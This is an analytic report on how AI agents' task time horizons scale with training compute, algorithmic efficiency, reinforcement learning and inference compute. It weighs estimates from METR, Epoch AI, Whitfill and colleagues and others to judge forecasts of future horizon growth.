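**Experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.** The basic model gives no role to the people who have ideas, write code and choose which experiments to run. How reasonable this simplification is depends on how well researchers can make up for missing compute. Tadepalli reports two conflicting estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, meaning that more researchers can largely replace missing compute. When they counted only experiments at frontier scale, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that more researchers can't replace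 missing compute at all.

Whitfill and colleagues address this in an appendix that adds labour *L* to the model. The research input becomes *E*^(1−*α*) *L*^*α*, where *α* is the weight on labour. Growth in staff then accounts for part of the growth in the horizon. Using Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6 times a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including staff changes the result so little because staff has grown much more slowly than compute, and because training compute raises the horizon directly, regardless of staff.

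This appendix mistakenly gives labour a weight of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, who gave that weight to compute. The error has a small effect: with R&D compute growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the formula gives a reduction of about 42% with the appendix's weights and 46% with the original ones. Ho and Whitfill also put OpenAI's staff growth at 2.3 times a year since late 2022, which would lower the second figure to 44%. If money for chips ran short, hiring would probably slow too, which would bring the reduction back towards 50%. These calculations assume that the researchers are people. The number of AI agents doing research could grow much faster than a company's staff, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep accelerating AI progress without more compute.

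Ho and Whitfill raise another difficulty, which is that a developer also learns from other companies and from universities, so a slowdown at OpenAI alone would hold back its algorithms less than the model implies. This objection mostly disappears if the whole industry slows down.

OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its agents both grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. This alone doesn't show that the elasticity was constant, because it could have declined while faster algorithmic progress kept the horizon on the same path. The argument rules this out only by assuming that algorithmic progress followed experimental compute, so the premise about exponential growth is no stronger than that assumption. The Llama and Qwen data give some reason to doubt that the elasticity was constant, since their slope declined at the top of the range.

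*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model that also ties the horizon to effective compute, does not assume a constant slope and allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier or harder than the last. Its main argument for easier doublings is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This is a fair point about the distant future, but it doesn't show whether the curve had started to bend by 2024. Whitfill and colleagues claim only that a power law described the data over many orders of magnitude and is a reasonable guess for what comes next. The faster horizon growth since 2024 is a more immediate challenge to the assumption of a constant slope.

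**Training and experiments take stable shares.** This is the easiest premise to break, because a developer can simply decide to spend more of its compute on training. Whitfill and colleagues derive the resulting error. The bracket that multiplies *e* gains an extra term,

$$\left(s_E - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, s_C\right)\left(\text{growth of } C - \text{growth of } E\right)$$

where *s*_*E* and *s*_*C* are the shares of experiments and training. The term vanishes if training and experiments grow equally fast, or if experiments take *λ*/*β* times as much compute as training. They consider both conditions plausible. The second looks doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper they assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute, so experiments take nine times as much, while *λ*/*β* is about 1.

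The error can be large enough to hide a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose R&D compute grows 2.2 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's whole compute stock, while training compute still grows fivefold a year from a tenth of the total. Experimental compute then grows about twofold a year. The simple formula predicts that the horizon grows by 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, but the full formula predicts 0.45. That is slightly more than the simple formula gives for OpenAI's past compute growth of 0.5 orders a year, so horizon growth would not slow at first. After two years, however, training would take about half of all R&D compute and could no longer outgrow the total by so much. The proportionality result is therefore better suited to forecasts over five or ten years than over one or two.

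### Efficiency estimates that come from the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues also report that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Because they obtained this figure by rearranging the growth equation, it can't be used to test the elasticity:

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\text{growth of } H}{e} - \text{growth of } C$$

Any elasticity would pass this test. For example, if the Llama and Qwen slope had been 0.25, this equation would have given efficiency growth of about 27 times a year, and dividing horizon growth by the resulting growth of effective compute would have returned 0.25.

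They did legitimately compare 3.5 with an estimate that does not depend on the horizon, the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and the two are close. This is the same comparison as 2.9 against 2.8, made in the other direction, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. It is also a lenient comparison, because an interval from 1.9 to 37 contains the estimates of twofold, threefold, sixfold and tenfold growth.

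The figure has since travelled into other work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to better algorithms, with a range from 31% to 71%, by dividing the inferred efficiency growth by the growth of effective compute. Substituting the equation above turns this share into

$$1 - e \times \frac{\text{growth of } C}{\text{growth of } H}$$

which contains no separate measurement of algorithms at all. Tadepalli applies the share to the faster horizon growth since 2023, although it came from the longer and slower trend. With the same elasticity and compute growth, the formula would give about 65% for the later period. As cross-checks, Tadepalli gets 52% from Ho and colleagues' capability scores and 40% from the loss-based efficiency rate. Only the last of these avoids both the horizon and the benchmark scores that track it.

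The 7.7-fold gain per tenfold increase in R&D compute also depends on an assumed rate of efficiency growth. Ho and Whitfill got their *λ*/*β* of 0.95 by dividing an assumed efficiency growth of 1.1 a year (in natural logarithms, equal to threefold) by the growth of research inputs, about 1.15. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, *λ*/*β* would be 1.56 and the gain would be about 14-fold.

Efficiency estimates fitted to benchmarks share the circularity in part. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score *c* predicts the horizon in minutes as

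$$H = e^{\,3.69c \,-\, 4.58}$$

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. If this formula were exact, capability would just be the horizon on another scale. Horizon growth would be 3.69 times capability growth, effective compute growth would be capability growth divided by *k*, and the elasticity would come out as 3.69 × *k* in any period. With their average *k* of 0.168 that is 0.62, a gain of 4.2-fold per tenfold. The growth rates have dropped out entirely, and what remains is the slope within the Llama families, converted into minutes.

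The formula is inexact (R² of 0.85), so comparing benchmark-based efficiency with horizon growth is still somewhat informative. But the calculation is more useful as another estimate with methods held fixed than as a historical test. It gives gains of 4.6-fold for the original Llama models, 5.5-fold for Llama 2 and 2.8-fold for Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues also found a 2.8-fold gain, and Llama 3.1 was one of the two families they used, so their result may partly reflect a family whose horizon grows unusually slowly with compute. However, the conversion formula comes from the models METR tested, and small Llama models may have shorter horizons than their benchmark scores suggest.

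### What slower compute growth would do to the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by taking the ratio of horizon growth to R&D compute growth in OpenAI's data and multiplying it by projected compute growth. This requires neither *λ*/*β* nor an estimate of efficiency. The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in the press, and continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. It assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

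Agents would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they would complete them seven years later than on the old trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the growth needed to reach a given length happens after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so with a seven-month doubling time it reaches any given length about 16 months later. All of that extra growth happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves in 2028, for example, a milestone that the old trend puts in 2029 arrives in 2030, one year late, and a milestone due in 2032 arrives in 2036, four years late. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

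The delay would be longer if elasticity falls as compute rises, as the top of the Llama and Qwen data suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues modeled this, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven. They regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

Epoch AI's reason to expect a slowdown doesn't depend on one company's budget. The time between planning a project and deploying a model grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in the scale of investment. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing to the next step therefore have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI calculated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster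 from around 2030 to around 2035. Its estimated lead times could be too long, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

The forecast's dates are already outdated. By November 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours, or about a quarter of a working month. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, agents would reach a horizon of a full working month in early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The slowdown might then hardly delay the 50% milestone. The 80% milestone would come more than a year later on the same trend, so a slowdown from 2028 could still delay it considerably.

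## Whether each tenfold buys the same multiple at every task length and in every domain

A single elasticity is accurate only if ten times as much effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor whether an agent's horizon starts at three minutes or five hours, and whether the agent writes software or drives a car. The long-run averages don't show whether this is true, because they pool all task lengths and cover little besides software.

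### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as making a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They modelled the probability *p* that agent *j* succeeds on a task of length *t* as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

where *α*_*j* is the agent's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The function *f* is a spline, a flexible curve, which here can rise or stay level but never fall, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. If *f* is a straight line, the equation reduces to a version of METR's own model. A second version uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. It also gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, so two ten-minute tasks can differ, and it lets related tasks be hard or easy together.

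The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, so the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than the step from 30 to 300 minutes.

To check the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for a flat stretch comes from the pooled data.

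If ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the elasticity at any task length is inversely proportional to the slope of *f* at that length. At a constant elasticity of 0.45, raising the time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes would take 2.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast in that range (a made-up figure), the same increase would take 0.65 orders of magnitude, and the elasticity there would be 1.8.

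METR's published horizons don't show such a jump, because METR fits a straight line across all task lengths. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to METR's axis, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), while their own revised horizons were visibly further off. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability on these tasks more than task length. Each tenfold increase in effective compute could multiply the horizons on the chart by a constant factor without doing the same for the length of job an agent can do.

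### What happens to the bend around 2024

By METR's original estimates, reproduced on the course page *AI Doubling Rate*, leading models entered the flat stretch by early 2023 and left it around the end of 2024, close to when growth seemed to speed up. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022, and GPT-4 reached 5.4 minutes a year later. GPT-4o was at 9 minutes in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 19 minutes in June and o1-preview at 22 minutes in September. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 59 minutes.

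That timing looks suspicious, but growth on METR's scale was slow inside the stretch and fast after it.

| Position | Models compared | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 minutes | GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 9.4 months |
| Between 2 and 30 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1-preview (September 2024) | 8.9 months |
| Above 30 minutes | o3 (April 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | About 4.3 months |

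These two-point rates are rough, and the table leaves out the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was as fast as recent growth. With that step included, the horizon doubled every 7.4 months from GPT-2 to o1-preview. That is still much slower than the rate since o3, so the flat stretch did not create the bend in METR's chart. The abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated show the same pattern.

The revised horizons do make it harder to tell when growth sped up. If the curve has a flat stretch, a steady rise in ability makes the horizon grow slowly up to about two minutes, then jump quickly to half an hour. Some of the horizon growth during 2024 would then have required little improvement, and a trend that starts in January 2024 would overstate how fast agents progressed afterwards. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the estimated growth since early 2025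 barely changes. Growth still speeds up under the revised horizons, but the three-month doubling time measured from 2024 looks even less reliable.

The choice of tasks also affects measured horizons in this range. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change of suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

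Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that the bend comes from how METR assembled its suite. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single actions that take a person seconds, while most of the rest are longer projects from a collection called HCAST. A project succeeds only if many actions in a row succeed, so steady progress would look slow on the short tasks and faster on the long ones. Lewis finds that the raw score starts rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

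Lewis also doubts that the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, independently confirms the speed-up. Benchmarks released since 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. Both measures could therefore have sped up because test developers changed what they test.

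The mechanism is plausible and may explain part of the difference between growth before 2023 and growth now, but it fits the timing less well. GPT-4's five-minute horizon in March 2023 was already far beyond tasks that take seconds, yet the horizon took another 18 months to grow fourfold. If moving on to longer tasks were the whole explanation, growth should have picked up in 2023.

In Lewis's comparison of scores and horizons, a model's horizon doubles with about every additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes. A constant elasticity therefore means that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of percentage points to the score. These steady gains in score correspond to exponential growth in horizon because human completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder. That relationship could change on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle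 why it should hold beyond 30 hours, the length of their longest tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already 40 hours.

### Different domains

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to see whether its software trend was unusual. Where it had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. Otherwise it inferred the horizon from a model's overall score, a shortcut that Whitfill and colleagues later borrowed.

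On software, mathematics and science questions, AI had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Its horizon in self-driving grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. The table shows several of these rates, each divided by 1.43 orders of magnitude a year, the central benchmark-based estimate of growth in effective compute.

| Domain | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Horizon gain per tenfold |
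|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | About 3 months | 1.20 | 7.0× |
| METR's software tasks since 2024 | About 4 months | 0.90 | 4.3× |
| Slow end of software and reasoning | About 6 months | 0.60 | 2.6× |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | 0.18 | 1.3× |

A different estimate of effective compute growth would change every gain in the last column, but the elasticity for mathematics would still be almost seven times that for driving.

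The driving figure shouldn't count as an elasticity, though. Tesla trains its own system, so the effective compute behind leading language models isn't the relevant input. METR also used an entirely different method for driving, because a usable measure already existed, the average time between failures. The figure does show that exponential growth in one field of AI doesn't carry over to another at the same rate.

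The mathematics, science and programming benchmarks make a fairer comparison because they mostly test the same general models. Doubling times of two and six months imply elasticities that differ threefold. Some of that difference is measurement error. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, METR's shortcut based on overall scores gave faster growth than the detailed data, because success falls more steeply with task length than METR assumed in the shortcut. METR considers any single benchmark's result fairly noisy.

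On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a desktop or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, or about two years behind, but grew at similar rates. The same elasticity can fit all of these domains if the constant *k* in front of the power law is different for computer use.

Video question answering has no meaningful time horizon to compare with effective compute, because longer videos are hardly more difficult for models. Models answered more than half the questions about hour-long videos correctly. Even when METR counted only the parts of the video needed for the answer, it found little or no relationship between length and difficulty for GPT-4o mini.

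Domain-specific investment complicates the comparison between models that share their general training. For a domain *d*, horizon growth has two parts:

$$\text{growth of } H_d = e_d \times \text{growth of effective compute} + \text{growth of } s_d$$

Here *s*_*d* is the factor by which work aimed at that domain, such as practice problems, reinforcement learning tasks or better tools, has lengthened the horizon. The time horizon in mathematics grew by 1.20 orders of magnitude a year. That could mean an elasticity of 0.84 with no contribution from targeted work, or an elasticity of 0.40, which accounts for 0.57 orders, with targeted work supplying the other 0.63. We can't tell which from the growth rates alone. In experiments that kept methods fixed, Krajewski and colleagues found a different exponent for each benchmark, so elasticities probably do differ somewhat.

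Targeted work can have a large effect. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might reduce without more general training. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could also train for the tasks in METR's own suite that last a few hours, because HCAST's task descriptions are public and cybersecurity contests make up a large part of that small group.

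Horizons also differ widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The expected gap was about fourfold. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, and that gap doesn't appear to be growing quickly.

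Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers can most readily turn extra compute into longer horizons on tasks that a program can score. Almost all benchmarks consist of such tasks. METR adds that people may tend to publish benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, which would over-represent domains where horizons grow quickly. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly cover, so there is little reason to expect the gain per tenfold measured on software to hold there.

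A single elasticity could still hold across domains if each domain had its own algorithmic efficiency. Training on mathematics problems would then raise effective compute for mathematics but not for computer use. This definition is consistent, but it replaces one growth rate of effective compute with many, and researchers would need to measure each one without using that domain's time horizon.

### Whether doublings get harder or easier

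Two groups that forecast the horizon from effective compute disagree about which way the elasticity will move. In the curve that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to allow for levelling off, the elasticity at training compute *C* is

$$e(C) = b\, C^{\rho}$$

with *b* a constant. When *ρ* is zero, this is the ordinary power law. Their best fit to the Llama and Qwen models had a negative *ρ*, so the elasticity fell as compute rose.

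This curve (R² of 0.972) explained almost half of the variation that the power law did not, but an extra parameter can never make such a fit worse. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence for a decline weak and do not give a value for *ρ*.

Horizon growth held steady or sped up between 2019 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a steep decline in the elasticity. Training compute at the frontier grew by about four orders of magnitude over that period. With a *ρ* of −0.1, the elasticity would have fallen by about 60%, and horizon growth would have slowed by as much unless growth in effective compute accelerated. The levelling off among the Llama and Qwen models may therefore have more to do with how those families were trained than with long tasks in general.

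*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes, in its developers' preferred settings, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because its developers think the trend must curve upwards if AI is ever to beat people at tasks of every length.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, does not consider the faster growth since 2024 good evidence for this upward curve, because other benchmarks sped up too and there is no similar reason for their trends to curve upwards. The model derives the elasticity from the trend of horizon over time and an estimate of how fast effective compute grew, so it is not an independent measurement. The curvature comes largely from the developers' judgment.

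The horizon data alone don't settle whether each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. Someone replying to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* guessed that data going back to 2019 would best fit a straight line or a slight upward curve. That would be evidence against strong diminishing returns, but it describes the trend over time, and effective compute may not have grown at a constant rate.

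Whether each doubling of the horizon takes the same effective compute matters a lot for long-range forecasts. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming that it does moves the model's forecast for AI that fully automates coding from 2029 to 2034. The AI Futures Project has since put less weight on the horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites strong disagreement about whether the horizon curves upwards in effective compute, and gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. The horizon needed for full automation is also uncertain. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at 80% reliability.

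To show how far the assumptions diverge, this example starts with a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, and raises effective compute by a factor of 1,000. That increase would take two to three years at the central growth rates. The constant case keeps the elasticity at its measured value of 0.454. The falling case starts at that value and uses a *ρ* of −0.1, which lowers the elasticity by 21% with each tenfold increase in effective compute. In the rising case, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, so the first takes 0.66, the second 0.60 and the third 0.54. The rates of change in the falling and rising cases are illustrative.

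| Assumption | Horizon after 10× | After 100× | After 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity falls | 2.5 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
| Elasticity stays constant | 2.8 weeks | 8.1 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Doublings get easier | 2.9 weeks | 10.6 weeks | 53 weeks |

After three tenfold increases, the horizon is just over two months in the falling case and about a year in the rising one. The rising case reaches an infinite horizon after 6.6 orders of magnitude, less than five years away at 1.43 orders of magnitude a year. It does so because it assumes each doubling is easier than the last by the same percentage, and a small change in that percentage changes the date a lot.

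For the next tenfold increase, the choice among the three cases hardly matters, because they give horizons between 2.5 and 2.9 weeks and a single METR estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. Even after a hundredfold increase, the highest horizon is only twice the lowest. A constant elasticity is therefore a reasonable assumption for a year or so of software progress, though the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that the true curve may be less smooth than any of the three cases.

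## Whether growth since 2024 exceeds what inputs explain

Whitfill and colleagues measured an elasticity of 0.454 with methods held fixed. At that elasticity, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for time horizon to double every seven months, the old rate. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency must grow threefold, which matches the loss-based estimate.

At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the horizon grows by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute would have to grow by 1.0 / 0.454 = 2.2 orders a year, or about 160-fold. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow about 36-fold. The two central estimates of efficiency growth are threefold and sixfold a year.

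The alternative is to keep the input estimates and assume the elasticity rose. If efficiency grew threefold a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied the horizon by 2.9 in the years up to 2024 and by 7.7 since then. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the multipliers were 2.3 and 5.0.

At the old elasticity, the central input estimates predict that horizons grow by 0.51 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 5.6 to 7 months. That leaves 0.35 to 0.49 orders of magnitude a year unexplained, or a third to a half of the total. Over two years, this unexplained growth would make horizons 5 to 10 times as long as inputs predict.

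### Which conclusions survive other estimates

The table repeats the calculation for slower horizon growth and slower compute growth. The 4.9-month row uses the slow end of the interval that *AGI Progress Journal* gave for models released since 2023. The two lower rates of compute growth are included in case outsiders have overestimated the compute used in recent training runs. The lowest, 1.7-fold, comes from the rough comparison of GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.6.

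| Horizon doubling time | Effective compute growth needed per year | Efficiency growth needed if compute grows 4.5× | If compute grows 3.5× | If compute grows 1.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14× | 3× | 4× | 8× |
| 4.9 months | 42× | 9× | 12× | 25× |
| 4 months | 97× | 22× | 28× | 57× |
| 3.6 months | 160× | 36× | 46× | 95× |

A four-month doubling time leaves a smaller gap between the growth in time horizon and what inputs explain. To close it, efficiency would still have to grow 22-fold a year, or the gain in time horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute would have to be between 4.3 and 6.3.

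Slower compute growth raises the efficiency growth needed, but it doesn't leave more of the horizon growth unexplained. If the compute figures are too high, the efficiency figures are too low by the same factor, so the combined estimate from Ho and colleagues' equation stays at about 27-fold a year, which is the figure to compare with 97 or 160.

Errors in the other estimates could close the gap. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting everything developers do after pretraining, and the 4.9-month row requires only ninefold growth. That doubling time is plausible. Measuring directly from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours gives about five months, because the later speed-up only partly made up for a slow year after GPT-4. The gap would also close with an elasticity of 0.62, the value implied by Ho and colleagues' benchmark scores, since even a 3.6-month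 doubling time would then require only ninefold efficiency growth.

Horizon growth since 2024 exceeds what the old elasticity and the central input estimates predict, but the size of the excess is very uncertain. We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether a higher elasticity is a more likely explanation than faster efficiency growth. To judge that, we need to look at what developers changed in 2024.

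### Reinforcement learning from a small base

The obvious change was greater use of reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute, and OpenAI soon retired it. Developers instead gave existing pretrained models much more reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

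Reinforcement learning can raise the horizon quickly at first because it starts out using so little compute. Suppose it uses 1% as much as pretraining. Multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to total training compute. Another tenfold increase makes it equal to pretraining and raises the total by 82%. A third multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, developers can't expand reinforcement learning much faster than their training compute as a whole.

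DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an unusually clear example because outsiders can estimate its compute fairly well. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than a month later. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations and R1 about 4.0 × 10^24 in total, or 18% more. The time horizon rose 46%, from 18 to 27 minutes. At an elasticity of 0.454, 18% more compute should have lengthened it by only 8%. The confidence intervals on the two horizons overlap widely, but R1 also scored almost seven points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about as much as the frontier gained in half a year.

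OpenAI published two graphs with o1 showing that its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer (inference compute). Toby Ord compared the graphs and found that the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. A 100-fold increase in inference compute typically raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, so by this rough estimate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase for the same gain.

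If we convert these accuracies into horizons using METR's average slope of 0.6, going from 20% to 80% is equivalent to a 25-fold longer horizon. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the horizon by 5 for inference and by 2.2 for reinforcement learning. These figures are very rough because they are based on a single mathematics test and one early reasoning model.

If reinforcement learning supplied all of the 0.49 orders of magnitude of growth a year that the loss-based estimate leaves unexplained, its compute had to grow about 25-fold a year. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would have matched pretraining compute in about 17 months, around February 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute. Its contribution to growth would fall by more than half, and the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen to about 4.9 months.

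That is a slowdown, but not a return to a seven-month doubling time, because reinforcement learning compute would still be growing along with everything else. A full return would require each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to lengthen the time horizon by less than the last. There is some reason to expect this, because a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information however much compute the attempt used. Each bit therefore takes more compute as tasks get longer.

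By 2025, some developers had already used up much of the early advantage from scaling up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning took about a tenth as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between a tenth as much and an equal amount for xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, had a longer time horizon (137 minutes versus 110), even though Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a seventh as much training compute.

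More reinforcement learning alone is even less able to explain the gains in Anthropic's models. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, probably used less than 10^26, a limit that includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. If reinforcement learning rose from a tenth of the total to half, its compute grew at most 15-fold, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.6 at the rate above. The measured horizon grew about 13-fold. The shares are guesses, but no plausible shares would explain the difference. Anthropic must also have improved its methods, for example with better practice tasks, scoring or pretraining.

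Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. In this report's terms, that is a rise in algorithmic efficiency, which does not necessarily change the time horizon agents reach with a given amount of effective compute.

### Models with equal pretraining loss

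Kaplan published figures in December 2026 that help test this explanation. They give the pretraining loss of several OpenAI and Anthropic models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference must come from something other than better text prediction.

The table adds METR's horizons on its original task suite, as Epoch AI lists them. These horizons differ slightly from some later estimates. Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

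| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 91 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), also called 3.6 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 30 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 56 minutes |

OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon 4.3 times as long as GPT-4o's, and horizons tripled across the three Claude models in eight months. If loss defines effective compute, GPT-4o and o1 had the same amount, and so did the three Claude models, so a constant elasticity predicts equal horizons within each group. At an elasticity of 0.454, the observed gains would have required a 24-fold increase in effective compute from GPT-4o to o1 and an 11-fold increase across the Claude models. The gain from GPT-4o to o3, where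 loss fell by only 0.002, would have required an increase of about 160-fold.

The threefold yearly efficiency gain therefore can't describe the period after 2024, because it was estimated from loss, which reflects almost none of what made these agents better. Using the threefold figure for this period makes the growth in time horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute look much too high, which accounts for a good part of the jump from 2.9 to 7.7.

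GPT-4.5 is the opposite case. Its loss of 0.876 was well below o3's, but it scored 137 on AECI, 12 points lower. An estimate of effective compute based on loss would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

More recently, loss has fallen quickly. Anthropic's fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, with no comparable speed-up in ECI. Loss understated progress in 2024 and 2025, and by the same logic it could overstate progress in 2026, so replacing the threefold rate with a newer loss-based one wouldn't fix the calculation.

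Equal loss doesn't isolate the amount of reinforcement learning, because developers could also have improved how they did it or changed the data they used after pretraining. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 also thinks at length before acting, so part of its longer horizon comes from inference compute. Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an extended reasoning mode, yet the October version's horizon was about 1.6 times as long as the June version's. The gain is modest and both estimates are noisy, but it suggests that training after pretraining lengthened horizons even without longer reasoning.

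### More inference compute per task

Ord has argued that inference compute was the main driver of recent gains. In his view, reinforcement learning mostly trained models to make good use of longer reasoning, and the longer reasoning produced most of the improvement. The steeper line in OpenAI's second graph supports this. The source of the gains matters for forecasts because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If agents get better mainly by thinking longer, they will eventually cost as much per task as a person.

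Growth in inference compute could plausibly explain the gap. If horizon grows fivefold per tenfold increase in inference compute, then a fivefold yearly increase in inference compute per task would account for all of the unexplained 0.49 orders of magnitude. Effective compute doesn't include inference compute, so all of this growth would wrongly appear as a higher elasticity or better efficiency.

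Ryan Greenblatt replied that the cost per task can rise because agents use more compute on the same task, or because they do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Only the first is inference scaling in Ord's sense. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a task that takes a person one hour, and a year later its successor spends $50 on a task that takes a person ten hours. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the cost per hour of human work is still $5.

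Greenblatt's distinction weakens the claim that gains from inference must soon end. With a 3.6-month doubling time, an agent's time horizon grows tenfold each year. If the budget for a task at that horizon grows fivefold in that time, the agent's cost per hour of human work halves. Inference could therefore explain all the excess growth even as agents got cheaper relative to people.

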